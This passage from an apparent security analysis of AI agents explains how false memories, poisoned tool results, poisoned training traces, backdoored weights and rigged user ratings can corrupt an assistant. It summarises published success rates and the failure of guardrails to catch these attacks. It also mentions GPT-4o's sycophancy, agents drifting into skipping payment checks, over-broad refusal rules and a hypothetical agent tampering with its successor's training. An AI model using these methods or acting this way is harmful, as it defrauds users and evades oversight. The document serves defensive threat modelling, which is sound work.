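The 99.8% storage rate on GPT-5.5 and the 60–89% usage rate come from different tests. The first covers behaviour memories, and the second covers action memories that the assistant has already retrieved for a related request. Pulipaka and colleagues also estimated how often the whole chain succeeds when a separate model selects the memories. For related requests, the rate was 41.0–73.9% for behaviour memories and 3.0–66.0% for action memories, depending on the model. For unrelated requests, it never exceeded 5%.

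Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely stored action memories but still used them in 60% of the related tests once they were in its context. Its protection therefore comes mostly from not saving them, and a false note that enters its store by another route could still cause harm. GPT-5.5's storage rates depended on the surrounding software. They fell to 75.0% for behaviour and 46.5% for actions when a separate program managed the memory, and they also fell when the researchers gave GPT-5.5 a setup modelled on Claude's or Gemini's.

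The team then tried some attacks by hand on the public websites. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi in 22 of 25. The researchers had picked attacks that already worked in their tests, so these figures show that real products can store such memories, but not how often a new attack would succeed.

### Longer histories in MemoryDojo

Yang and colleagues also let their attacker act only once, by adding text to one tool result, normally in the first session. The agent then continued with its ordinary tasks. They built 155 sequences of up to 60 task sessions from office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging. The attacker's goals included sending a particular email and transferring $10.

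With a plain attack text and GPT-5.6 Luna as the model, the agent pursued the attacker's goal in 8% to 21% of later tasks, depending on the memory system. The researchers then had another model revise the text, using a description of each memory system and the results of trial runs in a separate environment. The middle columns show the results with these revised texts when all tasks came from one domain. In the last two columns, the tasks came from all four domains and the memory already held about 48 earlier conversations.

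| Memory system | What it keeps | Later tasks affected | Runs affected at least once | Later tasks, with history | Runs, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 44% | 71% | 4.7% | 31% |
| Graphiti | A graph of entities and relations | 9% | 30% | 1.5% | 13% |
| Letta | A core always in view, plus archives | 46% | 51% | 0% | 0% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 21% | 40% | 2.6% | 22% |
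| Memora | Facts linked to the original sessions | 30% | 67% | 5.3% | 45% |

Mixing the domains had already weakened the attacks, so the history doesn't account for the whole drop. But adding the history to the mixed tasks lowered both retrieval and attack success in every system. Letta changed most, with the share of later sessions that retrieved the attacker's content falling from 56% to 8%, perhaps because the existing memories influenced what went into its core.

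The results for Memora show why an analyst needs both measures. With a history in place, the attack affected only one in nineteen later tasks, yet it succeeded at least once in almost half the runs. An agent that handles hundreds of tasks a month has many opportunities to use a false memory, even if it rarely does so on any one task.

The memory's design also determines what a check has to cover. Graphiti stored nearly all the attack texts but brought the attacker's content back in only about a third of later sessions, because it returned extracted relations instead of the original wording. Memora can retrieve a harmless fact and then follow its link to the poisoned session the fact came from. A filter that examined only the first search results would miss that session.

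Without the added history, the attack succeeded less often over time in four of the systems. In Letta, it kept succeeding in about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later, because Letta supplies its core memory in every session.

### How far the later experiments answer the objection

The newer experiments largely resolve the objection about access, because they require only one document or tool result, with no shared memory, direct writing to the store or series of leading questions.

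MemoryDojo's tests with added history only partly answer the objection about empty memories. The added history consists of general conversations, which are unlikely to contradict a false instruction about a payment. In the health-record study, the legitimate records that mattered concerned the same patient as the attack. The closest comparison in MemoryDojo is a test that inserted the attack halfway through a series of tasks from the same domain. For A-MEM, this reduced the share of affected runs from 71% to 52%. The drop was much smaller than in the health-record study, though the earlier tasks didn't necessarily concern the attacker's target either.

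None of these teams tested a memory store that a group of employees had filled with accurate notes about one supplier over a year. Those notes might protect quite well against a false account number for that supplier. A new supplier with no notes would not have this protection, and there might be no accurate note to contradict a false preference about how to handle all invoices.

### What has happened in real products

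Researchers have demonstrated attacks on several products. The Cisco attack on Claude Code described earlier, known as MemoryTrap, covered the whole cycle, from writing to the memory to reading it in later sessions. Anthropic's fix acts on the reading side, so the analyst still has to ask who can write to the memory. Dash and colleagues also list cases involving Gemini and Amazon Bedrock as real-world incidents, but these come from a security researcher and from a research unit at the security company Palo Alto Networks, so they are stronger evidence that such attacks are possible than that attackers have carried them out.

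In February 2026, Microsoft reported real-world cases of "AI recommendation poisoning". Its security team found companies placing instructions in the links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking a button opened the visitor's assistant with a request that included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. This method doesn't require breaking into any system, and the motive is ordinary marketing.

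Businesses have used links to try to plant memories in other people's assistants. Such a link is evidence of an attempt, but showing an effect would also require finding the stored memory and a recommendation that changed because of it. Researchers have shown that popular assistants will store false memories and that agents in test environments will act on them. There seems to be no public record of a criminal using a planted memory to make a company's agent move money or a hospital's agent confuse two patients.

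### Drift without an attacker

An agent's memory can also make it less safe even when every entry is genuine. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports tests of SE-Agent, a coding agent, running on Qwen3-Coder-480B. After the agent accumulated experience in its memory, with no change to the model's weights, its refusals of harmful instructions fell by 45% and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

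In another experiment, the researchers gave several models a memory of past successes and failures. Unsafe behaviour appeared only when the models had this memory. The agents could learn simple rules that had coincided with past success and apply them in situations where following those rules caused harm.

The purchasing assistant could drift in the same way. Suppose it notes that users are happier and tasks finish sooner when it doesn't suggest phoning suppliers to confirm a change of bank details. For months every change is genuine, so the notes are accurate. The assistant stops suggesting the call, and doesn't suggest one when a fraudulent change arrives.

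Yu and colleagues' experiments with retrieved documents suggest that some of SE-Agent's change may come from having more text in the context, so it is unclear how much comes from the content of the memories. A comparison with an equally long but irrelevant memory would help to separate the two. The 20.6% figure also covers only one agent on one set of coding tasks.

Pulipaka and colleagues cite work from 2025 and 2026 in which stored memories influenced unrelated conversations or made assistants more likely to agree with their users. Agents that refine their own procedures carry a similar risk, because they can entrench an accidental mistake as easily as one planted by an attacker.

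Drift is hard to investigate because there is no attacker to find. A record of where each note came from will list only legitimate sources, and each note may be true. The firm can detect the change only by retesting the assistant with its accumulated memory.

### What to ask about a memory store

The answers may differ between the private and the team memories, so the firm should go through these questions for each.

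- Which of the four write channels does the agent use, and can a document or message that it merely reads set one of them off?
- Does a note keep the source of each statement when the software summarises or merges it, and does the model see that source later?
- Does the software load memories into every session or only when the agent searches for them, and do any end up in the system prompt?
- Who else's sessions can read a note, and are any of those people allowed to approve things that the original user was not?
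- How many honest notes cover the same supplier, customer or patient, and which subjects have none?
- When a search returns a note, what else comes with it through links, and does any check cover that material?
- Can the agent create or change a reusable procedure without a person reading it?
- If someone deletes a false note, can they also find the notes that the agent wrote after acting on it?
- Has the firm tested the agent's refusals and payment checks with this month's memory loaded, or only with an empty one?

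## Tracing attacks that pass from one component to another

Suppose the purchasing firm asks three people to review one component each. The training reviewer confirms that the hash of the weights matches and that every trace in the monthly training set comes from the firm's own log. The retrieval reviewer checks who can upload documents and scans documents and web pages for hidden instructions. The memory reviewer confirms that only the assistant can write to the team memories. All three approve, and each is right about their own component.

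However, each reviewer relies on a check that nobody made. The training reviewer trusts the log and the memory reviewer trusts the notes because the assistant wrote both. The retrieval reviewer worries little about a false statement on a web page, because the page leaves the context when the session ends. The statement can therefore pass from the page into a note, then into a trace and then into the weights without anyone checking whether it is true.

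Researchers have divided the subject similarly. *SilentCall* (2026), a paper on backdoors in agents' tool calls, observes that much work on agent security examines prompts, documents and memories while keeping the weights fixed. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, also complain that backdoors, retrieval and memory are studied separately. Most published success rates therefore describe one step of a longer attack.

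### Drawing the routes

The inventory shows who could reach each store. To trace how they could reach it, the analyst draws a graph with nodes for every store, dataset and component, the model weights, outside writers, and consequential actions such as payments and outgoing emails. An arrow from A to B means that content in A can enter B or change what B does. The weights have an arrow from the training set and another to every session.

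Beside each arrow the analyst notes what moves the content, which check examines it, how long the step takes and whether the record of origin survives. The search then starts at each outside writer and follows the arrows until it reaches a consequential action. For the purchasing assistant, it finds routes such as these:

- Web page → session → payment
- Web page → session → team memory → later session → payment
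- Supplier's email → session → trace log → training set → weights → any session → payment

A diagram with a dozen nodes is small enough to search by hand. If only a few actions matter, it is quicker to start from those and work backwards.

To keep the search finite, the analyst doesn't let a route visit the same node twice. This rule hides loops, so they need a list of their own. The assistant has a short loop, in which a session writes a note that a later session reads, and a long one that passes through the weights:

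Dₙ = Select(traces produced with Wₙ and Mₙ)

Wₙ₊₁ = Train(Wₙ, Dₙ)

Wₙ stands for the weights in month *n*, Mₙ for the memories and Dₙ for the traces the firm selects for training. Each month's weights depend on what the assistant did with the previous month's weights, so a bad habit can persist after its original source is gone.

There is also a loop inside each session. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorAgent*, describe it with an update rule:

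xₜ₊₁ = xₜ ∪ {pₜ, mₜ, oₜ}

At each step, the agent adds its plan, the retrieved content and the tool's reply to the context for the next step. The researchers planted triggers at one of these three points, mostly without changing any weights. In agents running on a GPT model, the trigger persisted through later steps in 44% of attacks on planning, 78% of attacks on memory and 60% of attacks on tools.

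A trigger can persist without having any effect, and an attack's success depends heavily on the model. In a web-shopping test, the PoisonedRAG attack never succeeded with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but succeeded 95% of the time with Gemini 3 Flash. An arrow between components shows only that content can pass, so the analyst still has to find out how often it does.

### Malice in Agentland

The fullest published study of a route from outside content into an agent's weights is by Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*. It concerns a common way of training agents cheaply. A developer lets a strong "teacher" agent carry out tasks, records its traces and fine-tunes a smaller "student" model on them. The study defines three threat models:

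- **Poisoned traces.** The attacker poses as a data supplier and provides traces in which a harmless-looking trigger is followed by a malicious action.
- **A backdoored base model.** The attacker publishes a model that already contains the backdoor, and a developer fine-tunes it on clean data.
- **A poisoned environment.** The attacker controls a web page or tool that the teacher uses. Text planted there misleads the teacher into performing the malicious action, and the developer's own program records the result as a training example.

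The third attacker needs no access to the dataset. An ordinary prompt injection affects one session, but here the session becomes training data for the student model.

The researchers tested on 115 retail tasks and 25 airline tasks from τ-Bench, which simulates customer service with tools, and on WebArena-Lite, which has 165 tasks on realistic websites. The malicious action was to send the user's personal data, or the user's goal, to the attacker's server. Attack success is the share of tasks in which the agent did this when the trigger was present.

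| Training of the student | Benchmark and model | Poisoned examples | Tasks completed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | τ-Bench, Qwen2.5-7B | None | 22.6% | Not applicable |
| Clean traces | τ-Bench, Qwen2.5-7B | None | 41.7% | Not applicable |
| Poisoned traces | τ-Bench, Qwen2.5-7B | 200, a rate of 5% | 35.4% | 99.7% |
| Poisoned environment | τ-Bench, Qwen2.5-7B | 200 of 4,000 (5%) | 43.8% | 100% |
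| None | WebArena, Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0.6% | Not applicable |
| Poisoned environment | WebArena, Llama 3.1 8B | 1,242 of 54,000 (2.3%) | 16.3% | 91.7% |

Boisvert and colleagues report that the compromised models match clean ones at their tasks. On τ-Bench, the model trained on poisoned traces did somewhat worse than the clean one, though each score has a margin of about 2.6 points. Both did far better than the untrained model, so a developer with no clean version for comparison would see only an improvement.

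The attack's success rate rose sharply over a narrow range of poisoned traces. On τ-Bench, 40 had no effect, 80 produced the malicious action in 1% of tasks, and 100 produced it in 97%. On WebArena, the attack needed at least 225 examples to work at all, and 454 were enough for 99%. Larger models were not more resistant. With 200 poisoned traces, the attack succeeded about 99.7% of the time on Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion weights, and 47% of the time on the smallest, with 3 billion. The backdoor also carried over from one kind of task to another. When the researchers trained the 7-billion-weight model on retail tasks at the 5% poisoning rate and tested it on airline tasks, the attack succeeded 82% of the time.

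#### How the poisoned environment got past the developer

On WebArena, the researchers used an existing method for collecting traces without human supervision. Hundreds of agents running on Llama-3.1-70B explored the websites. A second agent using the same model read a summary of each exploration and wrote down the goal the steps seemed to serve. A third graded how well the steps fitted that goal, and the program kept only traces with high grades.

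The poisoned traces passed both stages. A trace can fit its goal well even if the agent sends data to a stranger before completing the task.

Boisvert and colleagues used the same planted text during collection and in the final test, so they asked whether this was just prompt injection. Before fine-tuning, the students followed that text in 17% of τ-Bench tasks and 41% of WebArena tasks. After fine-tuning, they followed it in 100% and 91.7%, so the training made them much more susceptible to this particular text.

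Some of the increase on WebArena may have come from training making the student more capable in general. The untrained student completed only 0.6% of its tasks, so it may not have been capable enough to carry out the attacker's instructions reliably. A student fine-tuned on clean traces would have been a better comparison. This explanation is less convincing on τ-Bench, where the untrained student was more competent.

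#### Later training and detection

To test the backdoored base model, the researchers fine-tuned models they had heavily poisoned on clean examples. The poisoning rates were 50% for τ-Bench and 25% for WebArena. Attack success stayed above 90% on τ-Bench after up to 5,000 clean examples and at 100% on WebArena. The clean WebArena data came from the same source as the poisoned data, with the bad examples removed.

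Reinforcement learning didn't help either. Starting from the τ-Bench model with 200 poisoned traces, the researchers ran three rounds of practice on 200 clean tasks and rewarded only task completion. The share of tasks completed rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, but attack success only fell from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared during practice, so the model's response to it never reduced the reward.

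*Thought-Transfer* (2026) reports a similar result for poisoned reasoning traces. Its attack on a Qwen model with 14 billion weights survived three more passes of training on an equally large set of clean data. These findings seem to conflict with Souly and colleagues' earlier experiment, in which 100,000 clean examples almost erased a backdoor. The τ-Bench test used far fewer clean examples and a much more heavily poisoned model, which may explain the difference.

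Four guardrail models, which classify text as safe or harmful, did badly at screening the training data. With poisoned traces, none found more than 8% of the malicious examples on either benchmark. The model with the highest detection rate on τ-Bench also rejected 52% of the clean data, because customer-service records contain many addresses and card numbers.

Screening worked better on the WebArena traces from the poisoned environment, which contain the attacker's instructions in plain text. AprielGuard found 69.3% of these traces with no false alarms, which would leave about 380 of the 1,242 undetected. On τ-Bench, the best detector would have missed 158 of 200. Boisvert and colleagues conclude that the remaining traces would be more than enough to compromise the student. That is plausible for τ-Bench, where 100 examples were enough in the other test. It is less certain for WebArena, because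 380 lies between the number that barely worked and the number that almost always worked, and the researchers don't report training a student on the filtered data.

Guardrails that monitored the finished agent as it ran also did little to stop attacks. On WebArena, LlamaFirewall reduced the attack success rate from 91.7% to 84.6%, and Granite Guardian didn't reduce it. On τ-Bench, the rate stayed at 100% with either guardrail.

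The last defence, Watch the Weights, finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights, then flags any task that activates those directions unusually strongly compared with a sample of normal tasks. It caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless τ-Bench tasks and all the harmless WebArena tasks, so its perfect detection rate means very little. It flagged so many harmless tasks because the sample of normal tasks differed too much from the real ones. A firm with a sample closer to its real tasks might get better results.

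*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a newer method that does not need such a sample. It analyses the weights without running the model and identifies a word fragment that may belong to a trigger. The method was right for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, but the two models used were much smaller than those in *Malice in Agentland*. Attackers could also push the trigger out of first place in the overall ranking by training their models to evade the method.

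The results for all three threat models come from small open models with tools that could send data to any address. Restricting outgoing connections would block this theft, although Boisvert and colleagues point out that an attacker could choose a different action, such as changing permissions or deleting records. When they made the agent visit the attacker's website instead, the attack succeeded in 69% of tasks, but the agent completed only 5% of its real work, which someone would probably notice.

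### Backdoors that stored text can trigger

A backdoor in the weights and a stored passage that triggers it can each look harmless alone. Tests of the model without the passage find nothing wrong, and a reviewer who reads the passage may see only an ordinary phrase. The agent takes the malicious action when it reads that phrase.

*Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents* (2024) tested an early version of this attack on a shopping agent. The trigger was the presence of a certain brand's products in the search results. Fifty poisoned training examples produced a success rate of 78%. The attack was harder to train than one whose trigger was in the user's request. Hu and colleagues found a similar gap between the rare string and the file paths in their pre-training experiment.

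*Kerkoporta* (2026) describes such a backdoor in a coding agent. A programmer asks for a list of unfinished items in the code, a tool returns a file that contains the trigger, and the agent makes the attacker's tool call. Training adjusts the weights only to predict the agent's own messages, using tool results as context. The model is therefore trained to respond to the trigger but not to produce it, which may make it harder for a tester to get the model to output the trigger.

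An attacker can also split the trigger between the user's request and the agent's environment. In *Chain-of-Trigger* (2025), the first part is in the request, and each part leads the agent to a place in the environment where it will find the next. Someone who reviews only the requests, or only the documents, sees just part of the trigger.

Zhang and Pei's attack, Back-Reveal, involves the weights, memory and retrieval together. The attacker fine-tunes an open model for a specialist field, plants a backdoor triggered by ordinary terms from that field, and publishes the model. When a user's question contains those terms, the model retrieves stored information about the user from memory and sends it to the attacker's server, hidden in what looks like a search request.

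The server replies with a relevant passage written so that a reranker will rank it highly. The passage can steer the conversation towards details the attacker still lacks, and it can include the trigger terms. If the model repeats those terms in its answer, the backdoor activates again on the next turn, even if the user's new message doesn't contain them. This requires an agent with memory and unrestricted outgoing connections, a combination Zhang and Pei consider common in systems that people build from open models. Hosted services with a short list of permitted connections are less exposed.

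A document that is harmless on its own can therefore still complete an attack on the purchasing firm. Deleting it would stop the misbehaviour in that store, but the trigger could return in new mail.

### Logs and memories as training data

The poisoned environment in *Malice in Agentland* is the closest published test of whether an agent's traces can carry an attack into new weights. It differs importantly from the purchasing firm's situation because the teacher's traces contained the attacker's own words, whereas the firm's would contain a note that the assistant wrote weeks earlier. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that follows a false memory through routine fine-tuning into the next version of the same agent.

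In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, Noor and Jiang (2026) studied a related loop that produces stored rules instead of weights. Their target, SED, is a security program that examines an agent's past sessions and generates a new rule after each harmful one. The attacker hid an instruction in content the agent read, and the agent followed it by adding an outsider to a private Slack channel. SED correctly classified this as harmful, but then generated a rule so broad that the agent also refused genuine requests to add people.

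Over ten runs, one such session reduced the agent's success on genuine requests of this kind from 50 out of 50 to 18 out of 50 (36%). In a second set of runs, the success rate after the session was 52%. Performance on unrelated tasks didn't drop, and the rule still blocked the original attack every time. Genuine requests were sometimes blocked in the same way without an attacker, when SED mistook a legitimate action for a harmful one.

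The loop also has limits as a route of attack. Noor and Jiang tried five more direct ways to corrupt SED, including forged evidence and malicious text inside a rule, and all of them failed. Three newer models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3, ignored the hidden instruction, so SED had no harmful session to learn from. A model that resists injections could break the purchasing firm's loop at the same point, but it might not stop a plausible false fact, which contains no instruction for the model to ignore.

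Text from one model can also reach another model's training data. Banerjee suggests that a poisoned agent might generate poisoned synthetic data that infects later models, though he offers this as a quick thought he hasn't fully tested. Subliminal learning, described earlier, makes this conceivable.

### Feedback from users

Many chatbots have buttons for rating an answer, and some developers train their models on the ratings. Every user of those chatbots can therefore influence the weights, but only in a limited way, because users can rate only what the model has already said.

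In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found a way around this restriction. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and gives a thumbs-up whenever it picks the false one. The random choice matters because the attacker would have nothing to reward if the model never produced the false statement, and the reward would change the model little if it always did.

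The researchers simulated this with Zephyr-7B, an open model, and 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them poisoned. They invented an animal and measured how often the model chose a false description of it in a multiple-choice question. The rate rose from 5% to 51%, and to 65% when the attacker's request also included the question to be corrupted. For false financial news, it rose from 34% to 81%. As with poisoned documents, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. With 100 among 10,000 ordinary ratings, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time.

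Open questions gave much weaker results. With the usual amounts of poison, the model didn't repeat the false facts when it answered in its own words. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were poisoned, the false claim appeared in only 16% of answers. But after 200 poisoned ratings, the model wrote the insecure version of the code in 60% of open programming tasks. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to make a model prefer something it can already do than to teach it a new fact.

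They also repeated the fictional-animal test with DPO, another common training method, and describe the effect as comparable, but their figures of 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open questions look much weaker. All the attacks ran on small open models without whatever protections commercial services have. A service could, for instance, limit how many ratings it uses from one account.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it also included changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they had weakened the main reward, which had kept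 flattery in check.

The new version did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no test before release measured flattery, and OpenAI released it. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the harm, and began restoring the old model on Monday.

There was no attacker in this case, and OpenAI doesn't say how much the ratings contributed compared with the other changes. But the case does show that ratings from some users can help change a model for all users. *LLM Hypnosis* reports that someone could do this on purpose, at least with a small model.

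### From one agent to another

One agent's output can enter another's store through a shared memory, a message or a document. For example, a supplier may use an agent to write quotations, and the purchasing assistant may save a summary of a quotation as a team note. Anyone who can mislead the supplier's agent can then reach the purchasing firm through a message from a genuine supplier's address. The analyst should therefore draw the supplier's agent as a node with its own incoming arrows.

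Banerjee describes how an attack could spread if millions of agents ran on the same backdoored model. One agent could include the trigger in an ordinary message and activate the backdoor in the next agent. If each affected agent passed the trigger to *r* others on average, the *n*th round would affect about *r*ⁿ new agents, so the attack would spread if *r* were above 1 and die out if it were below. The value of *r* would depend on how many agents share the weights, how often they exchange text and how often a summary drops the trigger.

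No one seems to have measured *r* for real agents, and Banerjee presents the idea as speculation. There is little research on how attacks spread between agents. Truong-Le and colleagues searched separately for multi-agent attacks, and that search supplied only 4 of the 98 sources in their review. The query-only attack on shared memory described earlier is related, but in that attack the content passes between users of one agent.

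### One route through the purchasing assistant

An attacker publishes a page about a trade portal where suppliers can register. The page contains no instructions, but it falsely states that the portal checks every registered supplier's invoices against their contracts. In the invented firm, only a ten-person accounts team deals with suppliers from this portal.

In March, one of the ten asks the assistant about the portal. The assistant reads the page and saves a note in the team memory that invoices from these suppliers need no further check. In later sessions it retrieves the note and skips the check. Most invoices are correct, so the payments go through and nobody complains.

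The team starts 1,500 sessions a month. Suppose the assistant retrieves the note in 80% of them and skips a check in half of those:

1,500 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 600 sessions

The firm trains on one trace in fifteen, so a random selection would include 40 of these. But its selection program picks short traces more often, and skipping a check makes a trace shorter. If that makes these traces three times as likely to be picked, the training set will contain 120 of them. In *Malice in Agentland*, 40 poisoned traces had no effect on τ-Bench and 100 were nearly always enough. Those numbers come from another model and another behaviour, so they can't be used to predict what will happen here, but they suggest that a preference for short traces, which nobody chose for security reasons, could decide whether the attack works.

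Before training, another program removes the memory notes from the traces because they contain personal details. The model then sees 120 examples in which the assistant pays an invoice from a portal supplier without checking it, and no example shows the note that caused this. Suppose the model learns the habit. Every check on the way has passed:

| Step | Check | Why the content passes |
|---|---|---|
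| Web page to session | Scan for hidden instructions | The page contains a false statement but no instruction |
| Session to team memory | Only the assistant can write | The assistant wrote the note |
| Team memory to later sessions | Only the team can read | The readers belong to the team |
| Sessions to trace log | None | The log records everything |
| Trace log to training set | Only completed tasks | The payments went through |
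| Training set to new weights | Tests on general purchasing tasks | No test involves a supplier from the portal |
| New weights to servers | Signature and hash | The firm signed exactly these weights |

In May, the assistant pays a fraudulent invoice. The firm finds the note and deletes it. With W₁ for the weights before the training and W₂ for those after it, the result is:

f(W₁, invoice and note) = pay without checking

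f(W₁, invoice) = check first

f(W₂, invoice) = pay without checking

Deleting the note would have stopped the behaviour with the old weights, but the new weights produce it without the note. The new signature covers weights that already contain this behaviour, so every hash check still passes.

If the firm had left the notes in the traces, the model might instead have learned to skip the check only when it reads such a note. Deleting the note would then have fixed the problem only until a similar sentence arrived in an email or on another page. In that case the firm would have trained a backdoor into its own model that strangers could trigger.

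Published experiments support several of the individual steps. When Yang and colleagues used plain attack texts, four of their five memory systems stored the attacker's content almost every time, and two retrieved it in more than 80% of later tasks. Boisvert and colleagues showed that poisoned traces can change a student model's weights. The step in between, where a remembered falsehood becomes a habit that no longer needs the memory, is an assumption in this example. No published test seems to have covered the whole route.

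If the route works, the firm can't repair the damage by restoring the March weights alone. A surviving copy of the note would bring the behaviour back at once, and the 600 traces in the log could bring it back in the next training run. Searching the log for the note's text would find many of those traces, but it would miss the ones that the new weights produced after the firm deleted the note, because in those sessions the assistant skipped the check without reading the note.

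## Estimating which paths matter most

The portal route is one of many on the purchasing firm's map, and the firm can't close them all at once. To decide where to start, it has to estimate how likely each attack is and how much damage it could do.

### Six criteria

The analyst compares the routes on six points:

- the access an attacker needs, from knowing an email address to controlling an engineer's account
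- the chance that the attack succeeds
- the number of sessions it reaches
- the time before anybody notices
- the harm each action does
- the cost of reversing the effects, if anyone can reverse them

Most of these fit into one estimate:

expected loss = p × (n × t × h + r)

Here *p* is the chance that the malicious content gets established, *n* the number of harmful actions per day, *t* the number of days before someone stops them, *h* the average harm per action and *r* the cost of reversal. Access affects *p*, so it has no separate term. Far more people can send the firm an email than can edit its training set, so the firm should expect more attempts by email.

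*A Methodology for Quantifying the Value of Cybersecurity Investments in the Navy* (Wilson, Arena and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar approach, with 12 scales grouped into exploitability and impact. In the list above, access and the chance of success measure exploitability, and the other four points measure impact.

The terms also affect one another. If the staff notice one harmful action in a hundred, an attack that causes 15 a day lasts about a week on average, while one that causes one a month lasts about eight years. The analyst therefore shouldn't assume that the attack with the widest reach also goes unnoticed for longest.

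### RAND's scores for five classes of attacker

RAND's report on weight theft shows one way to estimate *p* without data. The researchers asked experts how feasible each of the 38 attack vectors was for five classes of attacker, on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reuse the classes, which have these upper limits for a single operation:

| Class | People | Time | Budget |
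|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 |
| OC2, opportunistic professionals | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, or an insider with fewer resources but more access | Several months | $1 million |
| OC4, standard state operations | 100 specialists | A year | $10 million |
| OC5, top-priority state operations | 1,000 specialists | Years | $1 billion |

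A score roughly represents the chance that one operation by the most capable attackers in a class succeeds against an average technology company with basic security. It reflects whether the weakness exists, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk. RAND points out that many attempts together are more likely to succeed than the score for one attempt suggests.

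The scores are rough because most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND therefore calls the result a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion. The experts agreed more about weak attackers than about states, and most thought the feasibility of the AI-specific vectors was very uncertain. For the 2026 report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked for yes-or-no ratings and converted the totals to a five-point scale, so a score of 3 may not mean the same thing in both reports.

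RAND has no scores for poisoning that the purchasing firm could use. But the firm can ask its own experts RAND's question about each route on its map, replacing the average company with its own system. It should ask separately whether attackers would be willing to try, because an attack can be easy for someone who has nothing to gain from it.

### Who would try

Banerjee and Aarne name four kinds of attacker who might corrupt a frontier model. They consider nation-states the most likely because these states have the money, the skills and a record of sabotage, although they risk retaliation if caught. They rate insiders as moderately likely and single out executives, who can often override security controls. They give terrorist organisations the same rating but expect limited skills to push these groups towards crude poisoning of public datasets. The fourth kind is a misaligned AI agent, which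 might tamper with the training of its successor. Banerjee and Aarne thought that models at the time probably lacked the ability to do this but that later ones might soon have it.

They leave criminals who want money off the list because corrupting a model pays little compared with ransomware or stealing the weights, and takes more technical skill than the payoff justifies. They discuss one exception, in which an attacker biases a model that investment funds rely on and buys shares before the model recommends them. But the attacker couldn't predict how traders would use the advice, would have to time the purchases, and might attract regulators' attention.

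This reasoning is convincing for frontier training runs, but it doesn't apply to an agent that reads strangers' messages and prepares payments. The attacker doesn't need to influence a market, because the money can go straight to the attacker's account. The attack is also cheap. Suppose each message costs a criminal one dollar and one in 10,000 leads to a false payment of $20,000. The criminal then receives an average of two dollars per message, and an OC1 attacker could afford to send hundreds of them.

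Memory attacks also suit attackers with commercial motives. Pulipaka and colleagues found that false memories meant for commercial manipulation were among the easiest to plant. Once in the context, false memories promoting a product or brand influenced 41.5% of test conversations on average, the highest share of any type, even though half the conversations were on unrelated topics. The marketing links that Microsoft found show that businesses already try this.

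There is no public record of the payment fraud yet, perhaps because criminals can already deceive accounts staff by email without involving an agent. The firm should still put financially motivated attackers near the top of its list for retrieval and memory, because they need so little access.

### The chain for a stored memory

A false memory causes harm only if the agent stores it, later retrieves it and then acts on it:

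P(harm) = P(written) × P(retrieved | written) × P(acted on | written and retrieved)

The vertical bar means "given that". For action memories and related requests, GPT-5.5 stored 79%. A separate model retrieved 98.7% of those, and GPT-5.5 acted on 83.3% of the ones retrieved:

0.79 × 0.987 × 0.833 ≈ 0.65

Quoting only the last rate would overstate the attack's success. The error would be much larger for Claude Sonnet 4.6, because only 3 out of 100 action memories reached it in this test, and it acted on every one that did.

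The formula doesn't require the stages to be independent, provided that each rate comes from cases that passed the stage before. Combining rates from separate tests can give a wrong estimate. With behaviour memories, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 72 out of 100. When all 72 were in its context, 53 (73.6%) influenced its answers. When another model first selected the relevant ones, it chose 63, and 52 of those (82.5%) influenced Claude's answers. Multiplying the storage and selection rates by 73.6% would predict success in 46% of cases, but the measured figure was 52%. The selecting model seems to have left out mostly memories that Claude would have ignored anyway, though chance may explain part of the difference.

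Dependence can also make a combined estimate too high. In the OpenClaw tests by Dash and colleagues, conditional commands had the highest storage rate, 68%, and explicit commands the highest usage rate, 44%. Multiplying these two rates gives 30%, but multiplying each attack class's own two rates gives less than 10% for every class.

The low and high values should therefore each come from a complete chain measured for one attack on one system. The low value should reflect obstacles the firm actually has, such as a memory already full of accurate notes, while the high value should assume an attacker who has studied the firm's software. The analyst must also check the denominator of each percentage. MemoryDojo's figures for later tasks include tasks in which the agent never retrieved the attacker's content, so multiplying those figures by the number of retrievals would count the retrieval step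 twice.

### The memory estimate for the purchasing firm

Suppose a false note about payments to one supplier is already in the assistant's memory.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 2,000 a day, from 400 users | The invented firm |
| Sessions that retrieve the note | 1% | Assumed |
| Time before discovery | 30 days | Assumed |
| Share of retrievals that lead to a harmful action | 60–89% | Pulipaka and colleagues, for action memories and related requests |

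If all 400 users share the memory, the assistant reads the note 600 times:

2,000 × 30 × 0.01 = 600

600 × 0.60 = 360 and 600 × 0.89 = 534

The note therefore causes 360 to 534 harmful actions. If it were stored in one user's private memory, it would be available in only five sessions a day, or 150 in the month. The assistant would read it 1.5 times on average and take about one harmful action.

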